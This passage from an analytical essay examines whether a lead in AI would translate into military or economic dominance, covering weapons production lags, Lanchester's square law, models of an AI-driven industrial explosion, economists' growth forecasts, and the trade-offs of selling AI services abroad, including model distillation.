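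Ukraine's own figures suggest that drone production can grow faster than Epoch's world average. In December 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky promised that Ukraine would make a million drones the following year, which many people doubted. He said this July that Ukraine now makes 10 million a year and is aiming for 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). Ukraine made about two million in 2024, so output has roughly doubled each year since. Zelensky has reason to choose flattering numbers, however, and Ukrainian workshops could scale up assembly quickly because they buy many of their motors, batteries and electronics from China, which was already making them in large numbers.

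Most complex weapons need purpose-built factories. Epoch expects that a robot factory built with unlimited money would take 6 to 9 months in China, where 10 to 12 months is more usual, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Western companies can save time by converting a car plant, which takes 6 to 10 months in the United States. Finding workers should not be the main difficulty, since factories for 10 million humanoid robots a year would need about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

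The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year and a typical humanoid uses six, so the whole supply would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year. The limit from cycloidal reducers is the same, since the world makes two million a year and each humanoid uses four. For quadrupeds the limit is about 750,000. Epoch thinks suppliers could increase output 10- to 30-fold if demand suddenly surged, because making reducers requires micrometer precision but not clean rooms.

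Epoch assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the build-out, and it mostly sets aside robots that build more robots. An AI leader might beat its estimates, because AI could plan a production line before construction starts, guide inexperienced workers, and redesign a robot to use fewer scarce gears. AI could not make concrete cure much faster or install a machine tool that a supplier has not yet made. The Shanghai plant took about a third of the usual Western time without advanced AI, so Western governments could probably save more months by changing permits and procurement than by getting a better model.

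### Training and doctrine

A fighter pilot needs years of training, while a new drone can run a copy of existing software. AI may save more time in training than anywhere else. Armed forces could also store robotic aircraft for years and test them occasionally, as they do with missiles.

Commanders, mechanics and supply officers still have to learn what the new weapon can do. The Army has spent eight years and three acquisition efforts on an augmented-reality headset for soldiers. GAO found that the Army has produced nearly 10,000 units but still has no operational capability.

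Software can reach a headquarters much faster. The Pentagon integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, an official said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. That figure covers only the time taken to make the model available and doesn't show when officers began to rely on it. Political decisions can also reverse quick adoption. In July the Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by September 1, but within about a month it told them to wait.

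The Cipher Brief considers a lead of three to six months effectively meaningless militarily, as Horowitz's theory would predict. That goes too far for desk work. The NSA, for example, kept using Anthropic's Mythos during the Pentagon's ban and tested whether it could break into well-protected foreign networks. The claim is more convincing for combat units. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels 2026) advises American forces to assume they will have poor communications or none in most future operations, so a model that runs only in a distant data center would be of little use at the front. Daniels also treats buying AI that works in these conditions and teaching troops when to trust it as separate challenges.

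AI could write the manuals and run thousands of simulated exercises, but soldiers learn whether to trust a machine partly by watching it fail, which in peacetime requires field exercises. A RAND report co-written by Zachary Burdette recommends that American forces build their use of AI around mass, deception and mission command, in which senior officers set goals and local units decide how to reach them. A central AI could not simply take over those local decisions, because units at the front know things that headquarters does not.

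### The lags in the timing formula

The table below applies the formula for the leader's window, W = min(L + C′, D + R) − C, to these times, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. It keeps the countermeasure from the earlier worked example, so D + R is 30. For the two robot rows, the lag is four months of design plus the time to prepare a factory. The last three columns show the window in months.

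| Instrument | C | C′ | 6-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software for existing systems | 1 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Robot weapon, converted US factory | 12 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Robot weapon, new US factory | 28 | 12 | −10 | −4 | 2 |
| Cruise missile on the ERAM schedule | 26 | 26 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average major US program | 132 | 132 | −102 | −102 | −102 |

A longer lead helps most with weapons that the leader can field quickly. For the cruise missile, a 24-month lead is worth no more than a 6-month lead, because the countermeasure closes the window in every case. In the new-factory case, China would field the weapon first despite being a year behind in AI. The average major program would get a window only if AI cut the program's length from 132 months to less than 30.

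The robot rows are optimistic because they leave no time for hiring, training troops, or testing after the design phase. Every row also assumes the same time for a rival to develop a countermeasure, although a rival might block a piece of software within weeks and need many years to counter a new submarine.

### China's industrial base

The formula is about when each side fields its first usable weapons. A war between great powers would also depend on how many weapons each side can build and replace, and China has a large advantage in that.

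China accounts for nearly 30 percent of the world's manufacturing by value added, and the United States for about 17 percent. In 2024 Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000.

The gap is widest in shipbuilding. US Navy intelligence estimated, in a slide that became public in 2023, that China can build about 23 million tons of ships a year and the United States less than 100,000. Most Chinese yards build cargo ships, and switching them to warships would take time, but the United States has little spare capacity of any kind. GAO reports that the US Navy planned 20 Constellation-class frigates but cut the order to two after years of design problems. The first of its new Columbia-class nuclear missile submarines is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date.

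The Chinese company DJI dominates the world's consumer drone market, and even American military drones often contain Chinese parts. In late 2025 the US Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year, about as many as Ukraine now says it makes in two days. China also refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used in the magnets of drone motors, and has already restricted their export.

In the Second World War, American car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft. National Defense University's *Aerial Mass for Strategic Competition* (2022) describes a similar surge in military aircraft as highly unlikely today. The United States does make better jet engines and quieter submarines than China, and together with the European Union, Japan and South Korea it manufactures more than China does. Japanese and South Korean yards build most of the ships that China does not. But a leader that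 depends on its allies' factories has to persuade those allies to join its plans.

### Lanchester's square law

How much better do a smaller army's weapons have to be? The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple answer during the First World War. Suppose that A units fight B units and that every unit can aim at any enemy. Each A unit destroys a enemies per hour, and each B unit destroys b. The two sides then shrink at these rates:

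dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dA/dB = bB/(aA), or aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides gives

aA² − bB² = constant

If the constant is positive, A wins, because B reaches zero while A still has units left. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality per unit multiplied by the *square* of its numbers. If B has three times as many units as A, its strength is b(3A)² = 9bA², so A needs weapons nine times as good (a = 9b) to match it.

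A larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, so under Lanchester's square law its strength grows with the square of its numbers. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, RAND applied this law to the Me 262, a German jet of the Second World War. It rated the jet about nine times as lethal as the American P-51, so three times as many P-51s would have been enough to match it.

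In RAND's modern version, 300 high-quality robotic jets fight 950 cheaper drones. With the same ninefold advantage, the jets have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the drones have a strength of 950² = 902,500. The drones win, and about 304 of them survive (√(902,500 − 810,000)).

They might also cost less. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 drones cost as much as about 200 crewed jets, and each jet would have to be 22 times as good as a drone for the two forces to be evenly matched.

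RAND suggests that nine to one is about the largest quality advantage anyone can expect against a sophisticated opponent. This assumption is about the past and might not hold with advanced AI. In the Gulf War, Iraq lost almost 100 tanks for each one the coalition lost, though Iraq was hardly a sophisticated opponent. The Strategist's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* ranks what matters in a future air campaign as "numbers, persistence and technical quality—probably in that order".

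The square law holds only under certain assumptions. If soldiers fire into an area without seeing individual targets, a larger force also gives the enemy more to hit, so strength rises only in proportion to numbers. A smaller force can then match one three times its size with units that are only three times as good. The same is true in a narrow pass where only a few can fight at once. If one side is invisible or outranges the other, b is close to zero, and extra enemies hardly matter until the better side runs out of ammunition. When analysts fitted Lanchester's equations to daily losses in large battles such as Kursk, they did not find that the square law fit well.

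The law also assumes that everybody fights at the same time, but a cleverer force may be able to fight its enemy in parts. Suppose AI coordination lets the 300 jets fight the drones in two groups of 475, one after the other. About 255 jets remain after the first fight and about 200 after the second. The jets lost when they faced all 950 drones at once, but here they destroy every drone and keep two thirds of their force.

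The drones' side could respond with deception. If it sent two convincing decoys with every drone, the jets would waste two thirds of their shots, and their ninefold advantage would fall to threefold. RAND proposes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. It argues that better AI could not reliably see through this deception, because combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. That gives the hiding side little assurance, since an attacker more often needs a good guess than a perfect solution. Cheap decoys that make an attacker use up expensive missiles are a more reliable defense.

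### Fighting a prepared defense

Weisiger doubts that superior intelligence could often enable a small force to defeat a large one piece by piece. An army that gathers its forces in one place risks losing them to modern firepower. Defenders spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time. He argues that an AGI might find the way through such a defense with the fewest losses, but that those losses would still be substantial.

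He also expects capable opponents to be deliberately unpredictable, so that no plan works every time. His example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come, but the Allies could have cut off and encircled the advancing army if they had recognized the deception sooner. Even the best plan an AGI could have picked would have risked failure.

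France fell in six weeks even though the Allies had more tanks than Germany. An AI that could find gambles like Germany's and estimate their odds better than human generals would be very valuable, even if some of the gambles failed. A year later, Germany used similar methods against the Soviet Union and captured millions of soldiers. But the Soviets had space to retreat into, moved factories east, and nearly doubled their tank output each year. China also has a large territory and many factories, so it resembles the Soviet Union in 1941 more than France in 1940.

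The advantage from speed is also limited. AI-controlled swarms could overwhelm a local defense before any human could react, but Weisiger points out that in Ukraine every successful innovation soon meets a response. Both sides now use jammers and nets against drones. He expects AGI to widen the gap between armies that have mastered modern warfare and those that have not, but to add much less against an advanced opponent. Many of the benefits of speed would also arrive before AGI, when the rival would probably have similar systems.

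Weapons don't survive long in such a war, so an army needs constant replacements. Ukraine's claimed output of 10 million drones a year is about 27,000 a day. At that rate, a leader that had secretly stockpiled a million excellent drones would use them up in 37 days, or in about four months if each did the work of three. Larger weapons run out sooner. Ukraine makes only about 300 long-range drones a day and wants to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). A leader could win a short war from its stockpile, so its rival has a strong reason to prolong the fighting.

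Weisiger expects AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to take, because moving near them will become more dangerous. If so, an AI lead would be worth more to a state that wants to help an ally hold its territory than to one that wants to conquer a rival.

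## Economic growth and industrial output

Winning a long war against China would take more factories than the United States has, and AI might supply them. Some researchers think AI and robots could make the leading country's economy grow so fast that it eventually produced nearly all of the world's output, without the country attacking anyone or breaking a treaty.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Tom Davidson sets out this argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI.

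Rich economies have grown at fairly steady rates for a long time. If two countries both grow at 3 percent a year, the larger one stays larger by the same ratio. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to make more workers as well as more machines. Davidson expects growth to speed up as the economy gets bigger. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output Y:

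dY/dt = kY², which gives Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is starting output, t is time in years and k is a constant. Suppose k is 0.04, the leader starts with an output of 1.25 and the follower starts with 1.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2 |
| 19 | 25.00 | 4.17 | 6 |

The leader's output initially grows at 5 percent a year and the follower's at 4 percent. By year 19, the rates are 100 percent and 17 percent. The equation predicts infinite output for the leader in year 20, so it must fail before then, but Davidson's argument requires it to hold only until output doubles every couple of years.

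The follower in this example is always exactly five years behind, since it takes five years to reach the leader's starting size. That is far longer than any current AI lead. If the follower were six months behind, the leader would have grown twentyfold by year 19 but would be just 1.5 times the follower's size. A lead that short produces a huge gap in size only in the last few weeks before the equation breaks down.

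The equation also leaves out trade between countries. The United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to outgrow the rest of the world, the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster. Davidson concludes that to outgrow the rest, a country, or a group of countries that trade with each other, must start with more than half of world output.

He thinks an AI lead could take the United States past that mark. He says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (American output is now about a third of everyone else's. Multiplying that ratio by eight gives 8 to 3, or 73 percent of the world total.) The eightfold figure is generous. Angus Maddison's widely used estimates put Britain at about 3 percent of world output in 1700 and 9 percent in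 1870, and the rise is eightfold only if measured from around 1500. A threefold rise would leave the United States at almost exactly half. The United States and its allies already have more than half, so an alliance is the easier route.

No country makes everything it needs, however. For example, only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. He thinks it could avoid most of the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually, or by threatening to withdraw to get better terms. But he assumes that every country would lose the same share of its output, and a leader that imported its magnets and gears from the countries it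 was cutting off might lose much more than they did.

Outgrowing the world could also set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and partners who foresee this may refuse to begin. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a group together and that a national government can stop half its own economy from breaking away. The second reply is convincing for a single country but does not help an alliance, because Germany and Japan would have to trust the United States not to drop them later.

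The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries would buy, copy or steal the leader's technology. He thinks the leader could succeed only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop them.

Resources in space might make an economic lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the solar system's resources would have a far larger economy than any on Earth. If countries claimed these resources in proportion to their output, a country with 90 percent of world output could secure 90 percent of the solar system before its rivals caught up in technology.

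### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson's argument depends on an economy that can expand without more human workers. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), he and Rose Hadshar describe how such an economy might develop in three stages.

The growth in industrial output begins with AI directing human workers. An AI could watch a mechanic through a phone camera, explain each repair and reorganize the workshop. Davidson and Hadshar guess that workers could become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that office workers who lost their jobs could double the manual workforce. Combining these effects, they estimate that physical output would grow about tenfold. This looks high, because twice as many workers would need more machines, which would have to be built first.

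In the next stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robot factories. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it would double in about a year with today's hardware and plenty of AI to run it. American manufacturers have roughly two dollars of buildings and equipment for every dollar of value they add in a year, so they could replace that capital in about two years, or sooner if factories ran day and night. Robots would also get cheaper as manufacturers gained experience. Judging by other industries, the number of robots might have to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

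The last stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines assemble other objects. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which Davidson and Hadshar take as evidence that complex self-copying machines could too. This stage is much more speculative than a robot factory because nobody knows how to make a fly-sized machine that can rebuild an industrial economy.

### Binder's calculation

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, used government data to estimate the speed of the robot stage. He gives the details in a series called *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026).

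Binder starts with input-output tables. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom. The tables list, for instance, how much electricity and ore an aluminum smelter uses and how much aluminum an aircraft maker uses. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry needs. Binder uses the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries.

He then replaced all human labor with robots and computers, which he treated as more equipment for the economy to build. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, so the robots add little to the cost of production.

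Finally, he calculated how fast all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. An economy with only one industry shows how this works. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials and requires *b* dollars of buildings and machines, which wear out at a rate *d* per year. After paying for materials and repairs, the industry can spend the rest on expansion, so its growth rate is

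g = (1 − a − db)/b

With the invented values a = 0.5, b = 0.75 and d = 0.08, g is 0.59 a year, so output doubles every 1.2 years. Binder solved the same problem for hundreds of industries at once, then added complications one at a time.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Doubling time, current operating hours (years) | Doubling time, plants running 24 hours (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 |
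| Realistic costs for robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The calculation assumes no new inventions except those needed to automate work. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without people to staff them.

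The whole economy could not start doubling every year as soon as AGI arrived, because it produces too little machinery and does too little construction. Machinery is about 1 percent of American output, but it would be 17 percent in an economy growing as fast as possible. Construction would have to rise from about 5 percent to 20 percent. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses energy production as a stand-in for the size of the economy and finds that the economy would take about four years to double. Running every plant around the clock would cut this to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays would bring it back to about four. The next doubling would take roughly half as long.

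Once output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as an otherwise equal rival. With the current AI lead of four to nine months, it would produce only 1.3 to 1.7 times as much. China now manufactures about 1.75 times as much as the United States, so even a nine-month lead would leave American output slightly below China's.

Binder's figures also show that a country that builds faster could overtake one that leads in AI. The economy in his model grows at 0.70 a year if buildings take about six months to finish, and at 0.59 if they take two years. These times are close to Epoch AI's estimates for new robot factories in China and in the West. If both economies started from the same size and grew at these rates, China would overtake the United States in about three years if the American lead were six months, and in about thirteen if it were two years.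 Better AI might help Americans build faster, but the calculation suggests that saving a few months on every factory could soon matter more than a few months' lead in AI.

One weakness of the method is that its 402 industries are still broad categories. A table that groups all gears together cannot show a shortage of the precision reducers that robots need. Binder also lets each country produce everything new at home, although the United States now imports most of its computers.

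Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is, as the person who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), pointed out. Binder calculates what would follow from full automation, and argues that people who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation will not happen.

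### RAND's model of a growing lead

An industrial head start matters less if the follower can catch up later. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a model at RAND to find out when a lead shrinks and when it reinforces itself. The title is his term for a lead that keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

The model has two economies and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in hardware. When hardware is plentiful, the quality gap x and the deployment gap z change like this:

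dx/dt = −ax + βz and dz/dt = −cz + ρx

Copying closes the quality gap at rate *a*, and catch-up in adoption closes the deployment gap at rate *c*. Two effects work against this. β measures how much using AI helps a country improve it, and ρ measures how much improving AI increases its use. If *a* and *c* are positive, the lead shrinks when βρ is less than *ac* and grows when βρ is more than *ac*.

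Suppose copying and catch-up each close 20 percent of a gap per year, so *ac* is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead eventually shrinks by about 10 percent a year. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead eventually grows by about 10 percent a year.

A lead can grow in two other ways. In an intelligence explosion, *a* becomes negative and the quality gap widens by itself. If hardware is scarce, a richer leader can buy more of it, run more AI, learn from that and become richer still.

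Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen input values. The lead shrank in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 percent of these cases included an intelligence explosion. With a lead that large, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire yearly income.

These shares depend on the input ranges Sytsma chose, so they should not be read as probabilities. He let the technology gap's self-feedback take any value from −0.3 to 0.5 with equal likelihood, which by itself builds an intelligence explosion into more than 60 percent of the simulations. He also chose very wide ranges for β and ρ because nobody has data on them.

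Starting 24 months ahead rather than three had almost no effect on whether the lead grew or shrank. With fast investment, however, the longer head start raised the share of 100-fold gaps from 46 to 62 percent.

Sytsma also tested two responses the follower could make after the leader's income reached five times its own. The first, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and construction. The second, ecosystem containment, keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The next table shows how often each response prevented a 100-fold gap that would otherwise have appeared.

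| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Medium containment | 1% | 15% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped most when there was an intelligence explosion. In that case, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower began early, but its success rate fell quickly with delay. Without an intelligence explosion, strong denial worked nearly as well after a moderate delay. The results may overstate how well China could respond to an American lead. China could withhold rare earths and robot parts, but the United States and its allies control the supply of the most advanced chips.

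### Why many economists expect slower growth

The main argument against explosive growth comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, which compares production to a chain with weak links. Making one task cheap does little to raise output if the others stay slow. Jones and Tonetti find that machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' at the same kind of task. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk at Princeton, reports that automation accounts for about half of past growth.

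Computers are the best evidence for those who expect AI to have only modest effects on growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the American economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

Suppose every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and AI does some of them instantly and for free. If humans must still do a share s of the work, output can rise to at most 1/s times its old level, even if all workers move to the remaining tasks.

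| Share of work left to humans | Maximum output |
|---|---|
| 98% | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 5% | 20 times |

Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. Binder uses the same arithmetic but argues that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and that AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then. The two sides disagree mostly about how soon AI will do nearly everything.

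Even within Jones and Tonetti's framework, growth depends heavily on timing. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites their estimate that output might be 4 percent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. But their fastest scenario has the economy growing 13 percent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor himself forecasts at least 30 percent because he expects automation to come sooner.

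Most forecasters expect much slower growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median member of every group expected American GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study describes a rapid scenario for 2030 in which AI performs like a highly competent chief executive and robots can do every task in autonomous factories. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14 percent. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, the median economist would expect growth of only 3.5 percent in 2050 if it happened, and AI experts would expect 5.3 percent.

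An economy growing at 3.5 percent a year takes 20 years to double. That is hard to reconcile with robots that can run factories by themselves, unless governments restrict the robots or their owners choose not to build many more. Part of the explanation may be that the forecasters were predicting GDP, while Binder measures physical output. If robots made steel almost free, steel would become a tiny part of GDP however much was produced. But an army needs the steel itself, so a leader could greatly increase its military potential while its GDP grew only moderately.

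### What has happened so far

AI has already produced an investment boom. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on the AI buildout from 2025 to 2032. That is about 3.6 percent of American GDP a year, a larger share than went to railroads during their boom.

The AI boom has raised American output only slightly. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the economy would look like without the boom. He found in November that building data centers had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, and that the rise in AI stocks brought the total effect to about 0.6 percent.

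Imports explain most of the gap between spending and growth. By the third quarter of 2026, data center investment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment, so the spending mostly expanded production in other countries. American spending on factory construction fell by 22 percent in a year, whereas a country beginning an industrial explosion would be building many more factories and machine tools.

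Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects so far, and think the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points to a productivity measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder, which rose by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while labor productivity rose by about 2.5 percent.

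A few years of rapidly improving AI have not yet given the United States the industrial growth it would need to outproduce China. This does not refute Davidson or Binder, whose arguments apply once AI and robots can do almost all work. Carollo and colleagues themselves think that large and lasting productivity gains are likely.

### From output to power

If the leader did outgrow its rivals, it could turn the extra output into weapons. Under Lanchester's square law, a side with a quarter as many weapons as its opponent needs weapons sixteen times as good to make up the difference. Binder adds that an automated economy would need no workers to build its arsenal and fewer and fewer soldiers to use it, so even a country with a small population could become a great military power.

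A country with a smaller economy can compensate by spending a larger share of its output on arms. If the leader produces four times as much as a rival and spends 3 percent of its output on its military, the rival can match that with 12 percent. The Soviet Union remained a military equal of the United States for decades with an economy perhaps half the size. If the leader produced ten times as much, the rival would have to spend 30 percent, which few governments could keep up for long in peacetime. If it produced 100 times as much, the rival could not match its military spending even with its entire output.

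Reaching an output ten or a hundred times as large would take years, and the rival would notice before the buildup was finished. Satellites can photograph thousands of new factories and power plants, whereas a leader can hide a new model in a data center. In the formula for the leader's window, C is several years and D is short. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop a country from pulling ahead, so the leader in his analysis wins without fighting only if other countries allow it to pull ahead.

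More output also lets the leader offer other countries more. After the Second World War the United States made around half of the world's manufactured goods, and it gave Western Europe about $13 billion in Marshall Plan aid. Stalin refused the aid and made Poland and Czechoslovakia refuse it too. The aid helped bind the countries that received it to Washington and helped them recover. As they recovered, the American share of world output fell. The United States preferred rich allies to a permanent economic monopoly, and a future AI leader might make the same choice.

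A leader can also threaten to stop trading. An automated economy that made nearly everything at home would have less to fear from retaliation, which would make the threat more credible. But Sytsma stresses that even a decisive economic advantage does not guarantee that the leader can compel others. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies had more than half of world output, the share Davidson thinks a group needs to outgrow everyone else. They imposed some of the heaviest sanctions in history, but Russia sold its oil to China and India instead and continued the war.

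## Selling AI services and spreading the advantage

A country that leads in AI can earn money by selling access to its models abroad, and foreign customers come to depend on it. But selling also makes other countries more productive and lets rivals train their own models on the outputs. If the leader refuses to sell, customers may turn to a competitor whose models are only a few months behind.

### What a buyer gets

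Most customers of an AI company use its model by sending requests to a data center through an app or an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The company keeps the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It also decides who gets the newest version and can close an account at any time.

An AI company that cuts off a customer cannot take back work its model has already done. If a German manufacturer uses an American model to redesign its production line, the line keeps running after the manufacturer loses access to the model.

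| What the leader supplies | What the customer still has after a cutoff |
|---|---|
| Access through an app or API | Finished work, such as code, designs and repaired software |
| Weights | The model, but no newer versions |
| Rented chips | Any model it trained on them |
| Chips | The chips, until they wear out or become obsolete |

China's government made a similar distinction when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through APIs, websites and apps. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) gives the thresholds for large models: more than 10^26 operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for capability.

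The United States has restricted hardware for longer, and in November it extended its controls to rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Without such a rule, a Chinese company could train a model on American chips in Malaysia and keep the model when the lease ended.

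### Copying through the front door

A rival can also buy access in order to distill the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough to pass for ordinary heavy use.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies in a joint warning about distillation. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and believe it greatly shortens development. Blocking users in China does little to stop it, because the companies send requests through intermediaries that hide their origin.

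Sellers can make distillation harder, though they risk annoying honest customers. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, slowed itself down when someone seemed to be using it to train a "student model", according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?*. Keeping a model off the market is a stronger defense. Suppose rivals can match a model only by using its answers, and take four months to do so once it goes on sale. A developer that first uses the model in secret for six months has a ten-month lead but loses six months of sales.

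The developer gains less from secrecy if rivals learn mostly in other ways. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that published papers, open-weight models and researchers who move between countries spread the main ideas within months. Davidson thinks even OpenAI's presentation of its o1 model made similar models much easier to build, because it included a graph showing how performance rose with computing time. A ban on sales would therefore cost the leader all its foreign revenue but block only one of several ways rivals learn.

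### German factories run by American AI

Davidson worries more about customers who are not trying to copy anything. In his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, he points out that AI labor is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and people who can do manual work. Most of these are outside the United States. He imagines American superintelligent systems teaching workers in Germany to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. So he expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if the country has a big lead in AI.

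Competition between AI companies would determine who got the profits. If only one American company sold the services, it could charge German firms most of what they gained from using AI, but if several undercut each other, the German firms might keep most of that gain.

The United States has about 17 percent of world manufacturing, China has 30 percent, and everyone else has the remaining 53 percent. As a rough example, suppose that American AI triples the output of any factory that uses it, and that China has no comparable AI. American income is then the output of American factories plus the fees foreign customers pay for using the AI.

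| American policy | US output | Others' output | US share of world output | US income | US share of world income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sales abroad | 51 | 53 | 38% | 51 | 38% |
| Sales to all but China, fees take half the gain | 51 | 159 | 21% | 104 | 43% |
| Sales to all but China, fees take a tenth | 51 | 159 | 21% | 62 | 26% |

Selling makes the United States richer in both cases, but its share of the world's factory output falls by almost half. How much that matters depends on whom it sees as its rival. Selling to Germany, for example, makes it harder for the United States to dominate Germany but easier to outproduce China with Germany's help. If all its customers took its side, they and the United States would together produce seven times as much as China, compared with three and a half times if it sold nothing.

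The US government could ban the sales, but Davidson thinks this would massively reduce AI companies' revenue and might drive their customers to Chinese competitors. He also wonders whether American companies could use their profits to buy factories abroad, or tell their AIs not to help customers copy new technology. Foreign governments could block the purchases, and customers might avoid an AI they knew was withholding help.

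### Keeping the best AI in house

Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that a company with superintelligence would keep its best AI and inventions for itself and sell the second best. Customers would still buy, because everyone else's products would be far worse. The company would spend the proceeds on labor and raw materials to build factories that could expand by themselves. Once those factories outproduced the rest of the world, its trading partners would have a lot of money but could not buy the technology they needed to catch up.

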